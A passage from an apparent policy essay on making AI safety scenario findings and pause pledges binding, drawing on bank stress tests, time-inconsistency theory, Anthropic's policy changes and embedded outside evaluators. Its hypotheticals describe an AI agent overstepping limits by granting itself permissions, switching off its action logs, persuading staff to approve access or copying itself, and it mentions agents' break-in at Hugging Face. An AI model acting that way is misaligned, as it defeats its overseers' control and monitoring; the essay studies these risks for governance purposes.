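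Because of that purpose, the Federal Reserve let banks use models they had not fully validated, unless they also relied on those models for ordinary business decisions. Banks obtained waivers or exceptions under their own internal policies, according to the Federal Reserve's *Governance and Risk Management*. The permission makes sense for a pilot, but it also helps keep the findings advisory, because a bank would have to finish validating one of these models before basing its lending on it.

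The banks reported that estimates varied so much that they were hard to use for risk limits or strategic decisions. They planned to buy better data, improve their models and design scenarios that suited their own businesses. Most also considered the two policy scenarios orderly rather than stressful, so a capital rule tied to that part of the pilot might not have changed much.

An exercise without consequences is also easy to drop, because ending it leaves no requirement to replace. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies withdrew their principles for managing climate-related financial risk at large banks, which covered scenario analysis among other subjects. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce withdrawal of principles for climate-related financial risk management* (2025) explains that existing standards already require every bank to manage its risks effectively.

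An exercise that starts as exploratory can later become binding. The US recession test began in 2009 as an emergency measure, and eleven years later it was setting capital buffers by formula. But recession modellers had long records of unpaid loans to work with. Climate modellers have much less data that applies to the future they are describing, and modellers of AI risk have even less. An organiser could at least state in advance what would end the exploratory stage. For the British exercise, that might have been when firms' estimates for the same customers differed by a factor of two instead of ten.

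### The finding arrives after the money is spent

Suppose Larkfield spends $400 million on training Heron and expects to earn $300 million in the first year if it sells the model to everyone, or $180 million if it sells only to vetted customers. It signs contracts that promise open access from the launch date, with $50 million in penalties for breaking them. A week before launch, a scenario exercise suggests that selling it to everyone would be dangerous.

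The $400 million shouldn't affect the decision whether to restrict Heron, because Larkfield can't get it back either way. The contracts are a valid consideration, since they raise the cost of restricting Heron from $120 million to $170 million. Some of the reluctance to act on a late finding is therefore reasonable. The rest comes from the people who chose the plan and don't want it to have been a mistake.

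In 1992, business school researchers Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw published an experiment on that second kind of reluctance. Participants acted as managers at a beer company and chose whether to give extra marketing money to a light beer or a non-alcoholic beer. They then learned that the product they had picked was doing badly, and had to divide more money between the two. People in this position often put more money into their first choice to justify having made it.

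The researchers compared several ways of weakening that habit. Participants who set minimum results for their product in advance, knowing that missing them would mean a change of course, committed less to the failing product than people who had received no such help. Commitment also fell when the researchers made failure less threatening, and when they told participants they would be judged on how they reached the decision rather than on its outcome.

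The result supports setting triggers early, and the setup resembles a release decision in that the same person makes the first choice and then reviews it. But the participants were spending imaginary money in a single session, with no rival about to launch and no months in which to reconsider the minimum. They were also looking at sales figures, whereas a scenario describes harm that hasn't happened. The minimum wasn't binding, so writing down a number beforehand seems to help even when people are free to ignore it.

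Companies do sometimes abandon planned dates. OpenAI gave up its October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after bad test results, although no published rule required it to. Changing plans is easier if a company gets its findings before it signs anything. Scenario analysis can come early enough for that, but only if the exercise is quick. When British officials asked banks to work through a crisis like the one then under way, some replied that a new stress test would take months, since they ran such exercises only once a year for regulatory purposes. Haldane concluded that banks had been using stress tests to manage their regulators rather than their risks, and called this "regulatory camouflage".

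### Scenarios don't reliably change minds

A scenario that is only advice works by changing what people believe. Advocates of scenario planning expect people who have worked through several futures to be less sure of their favourite one and to choose better as a result, but the experimental evidence for this is mixed.

In 2015, Shardul Phadnis and co-authors reported field experiments with experts who judged long-range investments in freight transport. Using several scenarios did not, on average, make the experts more or less confident in their judgement. Their view of an investment changed according to how it fared in the scenario they were considering. After working with several scenarios, they also tended to favour more flexible investments.

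Scenarios did change people's views, but the direction depended on the story. Larkfield's board might become warier of selling Heron after reading about a gang that attacks hospitals, and keener after reading about hospital staff who use Heron to repair their systems. If it reads both, it may end up roughly where it started. Whoever picks the scenarios therefore has considerable influence. The preference for flexibility is more encouraging, since it would favour selling to vetted customers first over publishing the weights.

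Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reached a more favourable result in 2013. In their experiment, scenario planning improved the quality of decisions and reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently. For example, a safeguard that stops 90 attacks in 100 sounds better than one that lets 10 in 100 through.

The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. A board might become harder to mislead with a flattering description and still be no more doubtful about its plans. Both studies also measured judgements made in connection with an exercise, not what an organisation did months later with a deadline approaching. A rule depends less on whether an exercise changes directors' judgement or how long the change lasts. The people proposing the rule have to persuade the board once, when it adopts the rule, and after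 that the result counts even if the latest scenario persuades no director.

### A story that names no decision

Suppose Larkfield's staff work through a scenario about using Heron inside the company and write up this finding:

> A Heron agent working on Larkfield's code could give itself extra permissions over a weekend. Staff would probably not notice until Monday, and by then the agent could have switched off the logs of its actions. Larkfield should review its monitoring.

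Nobody at the company would object to this recommendation. The engineers could hold a meeting about monitoring, change nothing, and truthfully say they had followed it. To turn the finding into a rule, somebody has to answer the questions in the left-hand column.

| What the finding leaves open | Larkfield's rule |
|---|---|
| Which decision does it affect? | Whether Heron agents may change company code at night and on weekends |
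| What does Larkfield measure? | Staff plant 50 unauthorised permission changes, mostly at night and on weekends, and count how many the monitoring team reverses within an hour |
| What is the trigger? | The team reverses fewer than 48, or Larkfield has not completed a drill in the past three months |
| What happens then? | Heron agents can read code but not change it at night and on weekends, until a new drill reaches 48 |
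| Who can make an exception? | The board, for up to seven days, with published reasons |
| Who can change the rule? | The board, with ninety days' notice for any change that weakens it |

The threshold of 48 separates good monitoring from mediocre monitoring fairly well. A team that catches 98 percent of such changes in the long run would pass about 92 percent of the time, while a team that catches 90 percent would pass about 11 percent of the time. The scenario described the danger and suggested that speed matters, but people had to choose the threshold and everything else in the table. Some of those choices, such as stopping agents from working on Saturdays, belong to managers whom the scenario's writers can't overrule.

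Banks had the same gap between the people who wrote scenarios and the people who ran the business. The Basel Committee found that before 2008, the risk department at some banks ran stress tests in isolation, with little contact with the business areas, which often did not believe the analysis. Woods reported in 2022 that many firms could not yet say what their climate scenarios were for, or how the design served that purpose. He pointed out that an exercise covering several decades with a fixed balance sheet can reveal weaknesses in a business model and still be the wrong tool for setting capital. Choosing in advance which decision a scenario should inform would change its design.

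Larkfield's rule also misses part of the danger in the story. If a Heron agent persuaded an employee to approve the extra permissions, the change would be authorised, and a perfect score in the drill would not rule it out. A reader of the original story might think of that, so Larkfield should keep the story as well as the rule. This finding was easy to turn into a rule because it concerned one danger inside one company and needed no common unit of harm.

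### The case for leaving scenarios advisory

The Federal Reserve's pilot shows that banks will examine more risks than they have to when the results carry no penalty. Besides the hurricane in the Northeast, each bank chose a second disaster that mattered to its own loans, either a hurricane, flood or wildfire in the Southeast or Southwest. Most banks also tried to estimate at least one indirect effect, such as higher local unemployment or more expensive insurance, although the instructions didn't require it. If the results had set capital requirements, a bank that volunteered an extra source of losses would have raised its own requirement. The Federal Reserve also warned that prescribing methods and data more tightly would make estimates easier to compare, but could hide risks specific to one bank and stifle innovation.

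An AI developer needs that freedom even more, since many of its scenarios concern things no model has yet done, and most of the early ones will be wrong in some respect. An analyst at Larkfield should be able to write that Heron might deceive its testers without having to defend a probability or risk halting a $400 million project over a misjudgment.

Staff may also avoid writing the finding down. If a scenario that puts expected damage above Larkfield's tolerance automatically costs the company $120 million, the analyst's manager may suggest discussing it by phone first. The argument that consequences spoil a test is stronger here because Larkfield's own staff make the estimates. A state lawyer could also quote a written warning against the company in a case like California's suit against OpenAI.

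Yet Haldane's banker described the same silence when the results bound nobody. Bonuses, jobs and the expectation of a rescue were enough to keep people quiet. Leaving scenarios advisory avoids adding another reason for silence, but it doesn't make people candid.

A rule would remove some of the obstacles and make others worse. It would settle which decision a finding affects, and the company would not have to convince its board each time. It could also stop findings from arriving too late, if it barred Larkfield from signing customer contracts before a result existed. But it would make people more inclined to soften scenarios, because everyone from the analyst to the chief executive would have a new financial reason to call a severe one implausible. It would also discourage the voluntary extra work that made the Federal Reserve's pilot useful, and it would not narrow a tenfold gap between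 estimates.

Larkfield could avoid much of the harm by making the rule govern how a finding is handled instead of what it contains. For each scenario finding, the head of safety would have 60 days to propose a test with a trigger or decline in writing with reasons. Neither response would restrict Heron by itself, so the analyst could be wrong without stopping anything. Haldane suggested something similar for banks in 2009, with stress test results going to each bank's risk committee and executives periodically explaining how they intended to respond.

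The head of safety could still decline every finding, and an analyst who expects that may stop writing severe findings. Outsiders could write some of the scenarios, as the Federal Reserve does for its recession test, so that the company doesn't control how severe they are. But Larkfield would still need its own staff to supply details an outsider wouldn't know, such as that the operations team mutes an alarm during weekend maintenance. Those staff would need some assurance that they won't lose their bonuses for reporting such details.

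## Why a promise to pause is hard to keep, and what would make it hold

Larkfield could protect its analysts, write a sound trigger and still fail at the last step, because it has to follow the rule when it has the most to lose by obeying it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the planner's best choice when made but not when the time comes to carry it out.

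### The flood plain, the kidnapper and the mast

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government that doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain announces that it will never pay for dams there. If people believed this, nobody would build and the government would save its money. But people can work out that once enough families live there, the government will protect them, because by then that will be the better choice. So they build, and the government pays for the dams.

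The government learned nothing new after its announcement, and it still thought the flood plain should stay empty. The announcement failed because everyone could see that the government wouldn't want to follow through. Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers can do better by following a fixed rule than by picking the best action each time. Something then has to hold them to the rule.

Pre-commitment means doing something now that makes it impossible or harmful to abandon a plan later. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim sincerely promises to keep quiet, but once he is free he will have good reason to talk. Schelling suggested that the victim confess a compromising secret, which the kidnapper could reveal if the victim talked. This helps the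 victim because the kidnapper can now release him more safely.

Social theorist Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) takes its example from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast, tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release, and stops their ears with wax. The plan works because other people control the ropes and can't hear the song. A company that writes, interprets and amends its own promise has no one else to hold it to that promise.

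### What breaking the promise has to cost

Suppose Larkfield has grown since Heron and now earns $20 billion a year. It has promised to pause if a new model fails its test, and the model fails. Pausing would cost $3 billion, mostly from customers leaving, but would save the $0.5 billion Larkfield could expect to spend on lawsuits and clean-up after a release. A release might do far more harm to everyone else, but Larkfield wouldn't pay for that. Pausing therefore leaves the company $2.5 billion worse off, so if it cares only about money, it will keep its promise only if breaking it would cost a further $2.5 billion or more.

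Making the promise was still sensible. Suppose it brought Larkfield $1 billion through recruits who wanted a careful employer and customers who trusted the company, and Larkfield saw a one-in-ten chance of ever having to pause. The expected cost was a tenth of $2.5 billion, or $250 million, so making and keeping the promise was worth $750 million. But by the time the model fails, Larkfield has already received the $1 billion, and the cost of pausing is certain. Recruits and customers who foresee this incentive to break the promise will discount it from the start. Larkfield, like Schelling's victim, would therefore gain from giving somebody the means to punish it for breaking its promise.

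Existing fines are much too small for this. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.04 percent of the amount needed. The EU's maximum, 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, is the largest, though it applies to breaches of the AI Act rather than to broken promises as such. For Larkfield it comes to $600 million, less than a quarter of the $2.5 billion needed, so the company's reputation and conscience would have to provide the other $1.9 billion of deterrence. The EU's maximum would be enough only for a company with more than $83 billion in yearly revenue, and even that company might gamble that officials would never bring a case.

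Much of the $3 billion is business that Larkfield would lose to competitors. If the same rule stopped them too, the pause might cost Larkfield only $0.8 billion. The pause would still save it $0.5 billion, so a penalty of $0.3 billion would make up the difference. The EU's maximum penalty would be large enough even if Larkfield thought it had only a 50 percent chance of having to pay. In this example, binding the rivals cuts the necessary penalty by 88 percent without making the model any less dangerous.

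### Anthropic's pledge, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's central commitment in its 2023 policy was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The company withdrew this pledge after 29 months, before it had required a pause. Mowshowitz quotes the commitment in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post criticising the withdrawal.

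Anthropic's pledge to pause always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research centre, traces it through the versions of the policy. In 2023 the exception covered an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. It would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

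Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy started from a high standard that the company could lower if competitors didn't keep up. Version 3.0 starts from a lower standard, which Anthropic raises if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The company kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse but moved stronger ones, such as security against theft by foreign states, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

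Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, which left the risk neither clearly low nor clearly high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

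Karnofsky, who had helped invent if-then commitments, led the rewrite. He says that making one company pause alone was never a main aim, and that the early protections against misuse showed the commitments could make a company build safeguards quickly. But he saw no realistic way to meet the later requirements in time without stopping or nearly stopping development. Staff therefore knew that if they declared a model over the next threshold, the company might have to halt for years while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky didn't think they had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt pressure to find that models were below the threshold. His argument resembles Barr's about banks: a severe consequence can make the measurement less reliable.

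He also thought binding commitments were harder to choose well than he had once believed. Anthropic had put great effort into preventing the theft of its model weights, perhaps at the expense of ordinary security work that would have guarded against more kinds of attack. A company that has committed to the wrong measure can't easily move its people to a better one.

The critics' best argument is that people relied on the pledge. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. When someone complained online that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger pointed to the sentence about pausing and called the conditions "very clear". Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that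 the lines would never move. People decided whether to work for Anthropic or support it partly on the basis of the stronger reading, so the company had already benefited from the pledge, as with the $1 billion in the example.

Mowshowitz doesn't think Anthropic should have paused merely because it had once said it would, and he credits the company for admitting the change openly before it was forced to choose. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic should never have published it. Both complain that a company can be right to break a promise and still owe something for having made it. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's remaining commitments to work as statements of intent, and has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever makes a long and costly pause. The several weeks in 2026 when Anthropic held back its riskier training environments probably don't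 count as such a pause.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but later accepted it. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a company that breaks a pause pledge attracts far more scrutiny than one that publishes a report admitting high risk. A real pause would also have been a credible sign of danger. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause. If it had kept the pledge and used the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its model added little risk, even if that was false. They preferred an open withdrawal with new reports and goals. They also noted that Anthropic still mostly evaluates its own work, and that it could have bound itself in less burdensome ways, such as requiring the board to approve the release of its most capable models.

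The history fits the theory fairly well. Anthropic met the requirements that were manageable and withdrew the ones that would have forced it to stop. But the planner in Kydland and Prescott's example learns nothing new, whereas Anthropic says it learned a lot about its tests, about governments and about what safeguards cost. Outsiders can't easily tell whether new knowledge or commercial pressure led to the change, since a company under commercial pressure will also find reasons to think its old promise was a mistake.

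One piece of evidence for the critics is that Anthropic foresaw in 2023 that a reckless competitor might make pausing alone unwise, and wrote an exception for that case. It could have promised then to pause only if its main competitors were also bound to pause. That promise would have been far less impressive, but Anthropic might have kept it.

### Seven features of a promise that could hold

Larkfield could replace its pledge with this clause:

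> Before Larkfield sells a new model, outside testers run 200 break-in exercises on it with its safeguards on. An exercise that fails to run counts as a success for the attackers. If the attackers succeed in 30 or more exercises, Larkfield does not sell the model or begin training a larger one. The pause ends when the testers repeat the exercises and count fewer than 30 successes.

The clause covers four of the seven features in the table. The other three concern who can change the clause, what happens if rivals refuse to adopt it, and the consequences of breaking it.

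| Feature | Large US banks | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and consequence written before the test | Yes, in the buffer formula and the payout table | In part: some thresholds call for safeguards, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule calls for a pause |
| An outsider measures | Yes, the Federal Reserve with its own models | Outsiders test models, but no company has promised to act on their results |
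| An inconclusive result means a pause | No, but a bank without a result must still hold a 2.5 percent buffer | In part: OpenAI's 30-minute rule, and Anthropic's 2025 rule requiring stronger safeguards |
| Weaker rules need notice or outside consent | Yes, since a bank can't change its own rule | No |
| A stated condition for resuming | Yes, the limits ease as capital recovers | Rarely; Anthropic set one for its training environments in April 2026 |
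| The duty depends on rivals' conduct | Not needed, since the law covers every large bank | Only for safeguards; no company has a duty to pause if its rivals do |
| Breaking the rule costs as much as it gains | No set amount, but supervisors can fine a bank and remove its managers | No |

The example suggests that a duty to pause together and a penalty that matches the gain from breaking a promise would do the most to make the promise hold, but nobody has yet written either one. The rules in the banking column bind banks, while the Federal Reserve binds itself less tightly, as it showed when it froze banks' capital buffers for 2026.

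A developer also loses fewer customers during a pause if it sets a condition for resuming. Many will wait if they know that a repeat test takes six weeks, but an open-ended pause gives them a reason to leave.

Requiring advance notice protects a pledge less than it seems to. A 90-day wait would stop Larkfield from raising the trigger between a bad result and a launch, but it would not have saved Anthropic's pledge. Anthropic withdrew that pledge before any model had forced a pause, so it could have announced the change 90 days earlier with the same outcome. Only someone with the power to refuse the change could have kept the pledge in place. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which already approves the choice of outside reviewers, could hold a veto over any change that weakens the policy. But it might have agreed to this one, as Williams and Freund eventually did.

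### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, developers moved fastest on outside measurement. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with roughly the access an employee has, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Until then, outsiders had often tested only the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

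The pledge didn't specify who could be an evaluator or what evaluators could publish. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Amodei had also said that evaluators should publish their main findings without the company having editorial control. But unnamed people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports.

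On 15 October Anthropic announced terms for one evaluator, METR, that are close to its pledge. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators start on stricter terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

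OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with its four assessors are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask the team to redact confidential information but can't demand a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. The team can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the team may say so. Larkfield could copy that arrangement and add that a refusal counts as a failed exercise.

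Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks they plausibly satisfy the White House accord but don't satisfy Altman's pledge.

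Employees' willingness to talk matters as much as the contract. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, an evaluator who depends on employees to point out blind spots would learn less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

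None of these agreements requires a developer to act on an evaluator's findings. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner reports to an authority that can order the bank to act, whereas METR reports to the public. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

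The companies have nevertheless done the harder part of binding their decisions to test results, which is giving outside testers access. A year earlier, hardly any company gave the access that Larkfield's clause requires. A company that now gives it could adopt the clause by adding a trigger and a consequence. It would also have to let the testers decide what they test, because a company that sets the scope can leave out dangerous questions.

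### Rivals and penalties

Existing clauses about rivals, such as OpenAI's, mostly excuse a company from obligations. But Anthropic has added a clause saying it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar. Neither kind of clause commits a company to pause when others do.

Larkfield could sign its clause now and declare that it takes effect once, say, four of its five strongest competitors have signed the same text. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases similarly took effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that produced 55 percent of that group's emissions in 1990. Until enough competitors sign, signing costs Larkfield almost nothing. Afterwards the pause costs $0.8 billion instead of $3 billion, so Larkfield has much less reason to break the promise.

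Two competitors can stop the arrangement from taking effect by refusing to sign, and the companies that most need to be bound by it are the most likely to refuse. Competitors who agree to hold back products may also break competition law, so governments would probably have to approve the agreement. Each signatory would also need proof that the others were complying, which embedded evaluators could provide if every signatory admitted them.

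For the penalty, Larkfield could deposit money with a third party, which would give it to a public fund if the outside testers reported that the company had sold a model against the rule. A deposit of $2.5 billion would be enough if Larkfield paused alone. If tying up the money cost a net 2 percent a year, a believable promise would cost Larkfield $50 million annually. If competitors were bound too, a deposit of $0.3 billion would be enough, at a cost of $6 million a year. A court order to surrender the profits from a release would have a similar effect, and California has asked for one in its suit against OpenAI. But a company can't be sure in advance that a court would issue such an order, so the prospect deters less than money already deposited.

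A company could also apply Schelling's logic more cheaply by making the forbidden act impossible without someone else's help. For example, a cloud provider could refuse to serve Larkfield's model to customers until the testers file a passing result. The provider would then play the part of Ulysses's crew, but it would also lose revenue from the pause, so it would need its own reason to hold firm.

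### Three objections

**A fixed trigger may be wrong.** One reason is that the test is noisy, which Larkfield can fix by testing more. With the old 40 exercises and a trigger of four, a model half as dangerous as the limit Larkfield tolerates would set off the trigger about 58 percent of the time. With 200 exercises and a trigger of 30, it would do so only about 2 percent of the time, and a model at that limit would still have only about a 3 percent chance of not setting it off. Running five times as many exercises would cost little compared with a $3 billion pause.

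More exercises don't help if the company is measuring the wrong thing, which was Karnofsky's worry about weight security. A waiver granted by someone other than the company can deal with that, and so can an expiry date. If Larkfield's clause lapsed every two years unless the company and its outside testers both renewed it, a foolish rule would end without anyone breaking a promise. A dangerous company could also let a good rule lapse, so the expiry date should never fall between a test and the decision that depends on it.

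**Penalties for broken promises lead developers to write weak ones.** This is the most serious of the three objections. California's law already makes a vague promise safer for the developer than a precise one, and a $2.5 billion penalty for breaking a numerical promise would push developers much further towards vagueness. Penalties on voluntary promises therefore work only if something sets the minimum a promise must contain. A law could require every framework to name at least one measured trigger for stopping a release and an outside body to measure it, while letting the company propose the threshold. None of the American laws requires this.

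Another remedy is to tighten restrictions in steps, as the banks' payout limits do. Larkfield could sell only to vetted customers if the count reaches 30 and pause altogether at 40. A company near the first threshold would then lose less by crossing it, so it would have less reason to bend the test or refuse to promise anything. But the model that scores 35 would go on sale to some customers, and whether that is acceptable depends on how well the vetting works.

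**A pause by one company may not lower the total risk.** Heron's expected damage was $150 million a year, from twenty criminal groups. Suppose Larkfield withdraws Heron and 16 of the groups switch to a rival's model that is just as helpful. They would do $120 million in damage a year, so the pause would prevent only a fifth of the damage. If the rival's safeguards are worse and its model supplies the missing help twice as often, the 16 groups would do $240 million in damage, more than if Larkfield had not paused. Karnofsky makes a broader version of this argument. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that a pause called before the danger was evident would look like a false alarm.

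If no rival has a comparable model, the pause prevents the whole $150 million until somebody catches up. The type of danger also matters. If the worry is that a model will give itself permissions on Larkfield's own computers or copy itself elsewhere, criminals can't recreate that danger by switching to another supplier. The objection is therefore much stronger when the danger is misuse of a capability that is already widespread than when a model is the first to have a new one.

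Every competitor can also make this argument about every other, and Mowshowitz expects companies to use it as a nearly universal excuse. OpenAI's clause about rivals requires rigorous confirmation of what the rival has released, but OpenAI does the confirming. If Larkfield's outside testers had to find that a rival's model was as capable and no better protected, the company could still avoid a pointless pause, but only with evidence.

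### Binding a few tests and leaving the scenarios free

All of these objections grow stronger as a company makes more tests binding. Suppose each test has a 2 percent chance of stopping a safe model. A safe model's chance of a needless pause is then about 6 percent with three independent tests and about 18 percent with ten. A repeat test would end most of these pauses, but a company that had been through two or three would start looking for ways out of the whole scheme.

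This favours a mixed design in which a few tests are binding and the rest stay exploratory. Larkfield might make the 200 break-in exercises binding, along with the drill in which staff plant unauthorised permission changes. Its other scenarios would stay under the 60-day rule, which requires the head of safety to answer each finding but restricts nothing by itself.

Banking has already run both kinds of test side by side. Anthropic's current policy also mixes the two, but it is mostly exploratory. Its Risk Reports can be candid because their conclusions don't trigger a pause, and it publicly grades itself on goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Its firm commitments are mostly to keep protections it already has. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet those commitments.

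Under a mixed design, staff will give most of their attention to the tests that can stop a launch, as Anthropic's staff did with weight theft, and the next serious danger may come from a non-binding scenario. OpenAI, for example, had no published rule for the kind of break-in that its agents carried out at Hugging Face. Larkfield's 60-day rule would let such a scenario become binding, but the head of safety, who works for the company, controls that process.

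The outside testers should therefore also be able to add tests to the binding set. Once a year they could pick one exploratory scenario, write a test for it and publish the proposed trigger. Larkfield would have to adopt the test or publicly explain its refusal, and it could remove a test only with the testers' consent. Adding tests would increase false alarms, so as the set grew Larkfield would need to make each test more accurate or retire old tests that the testers agreed no longer measured anything useful.
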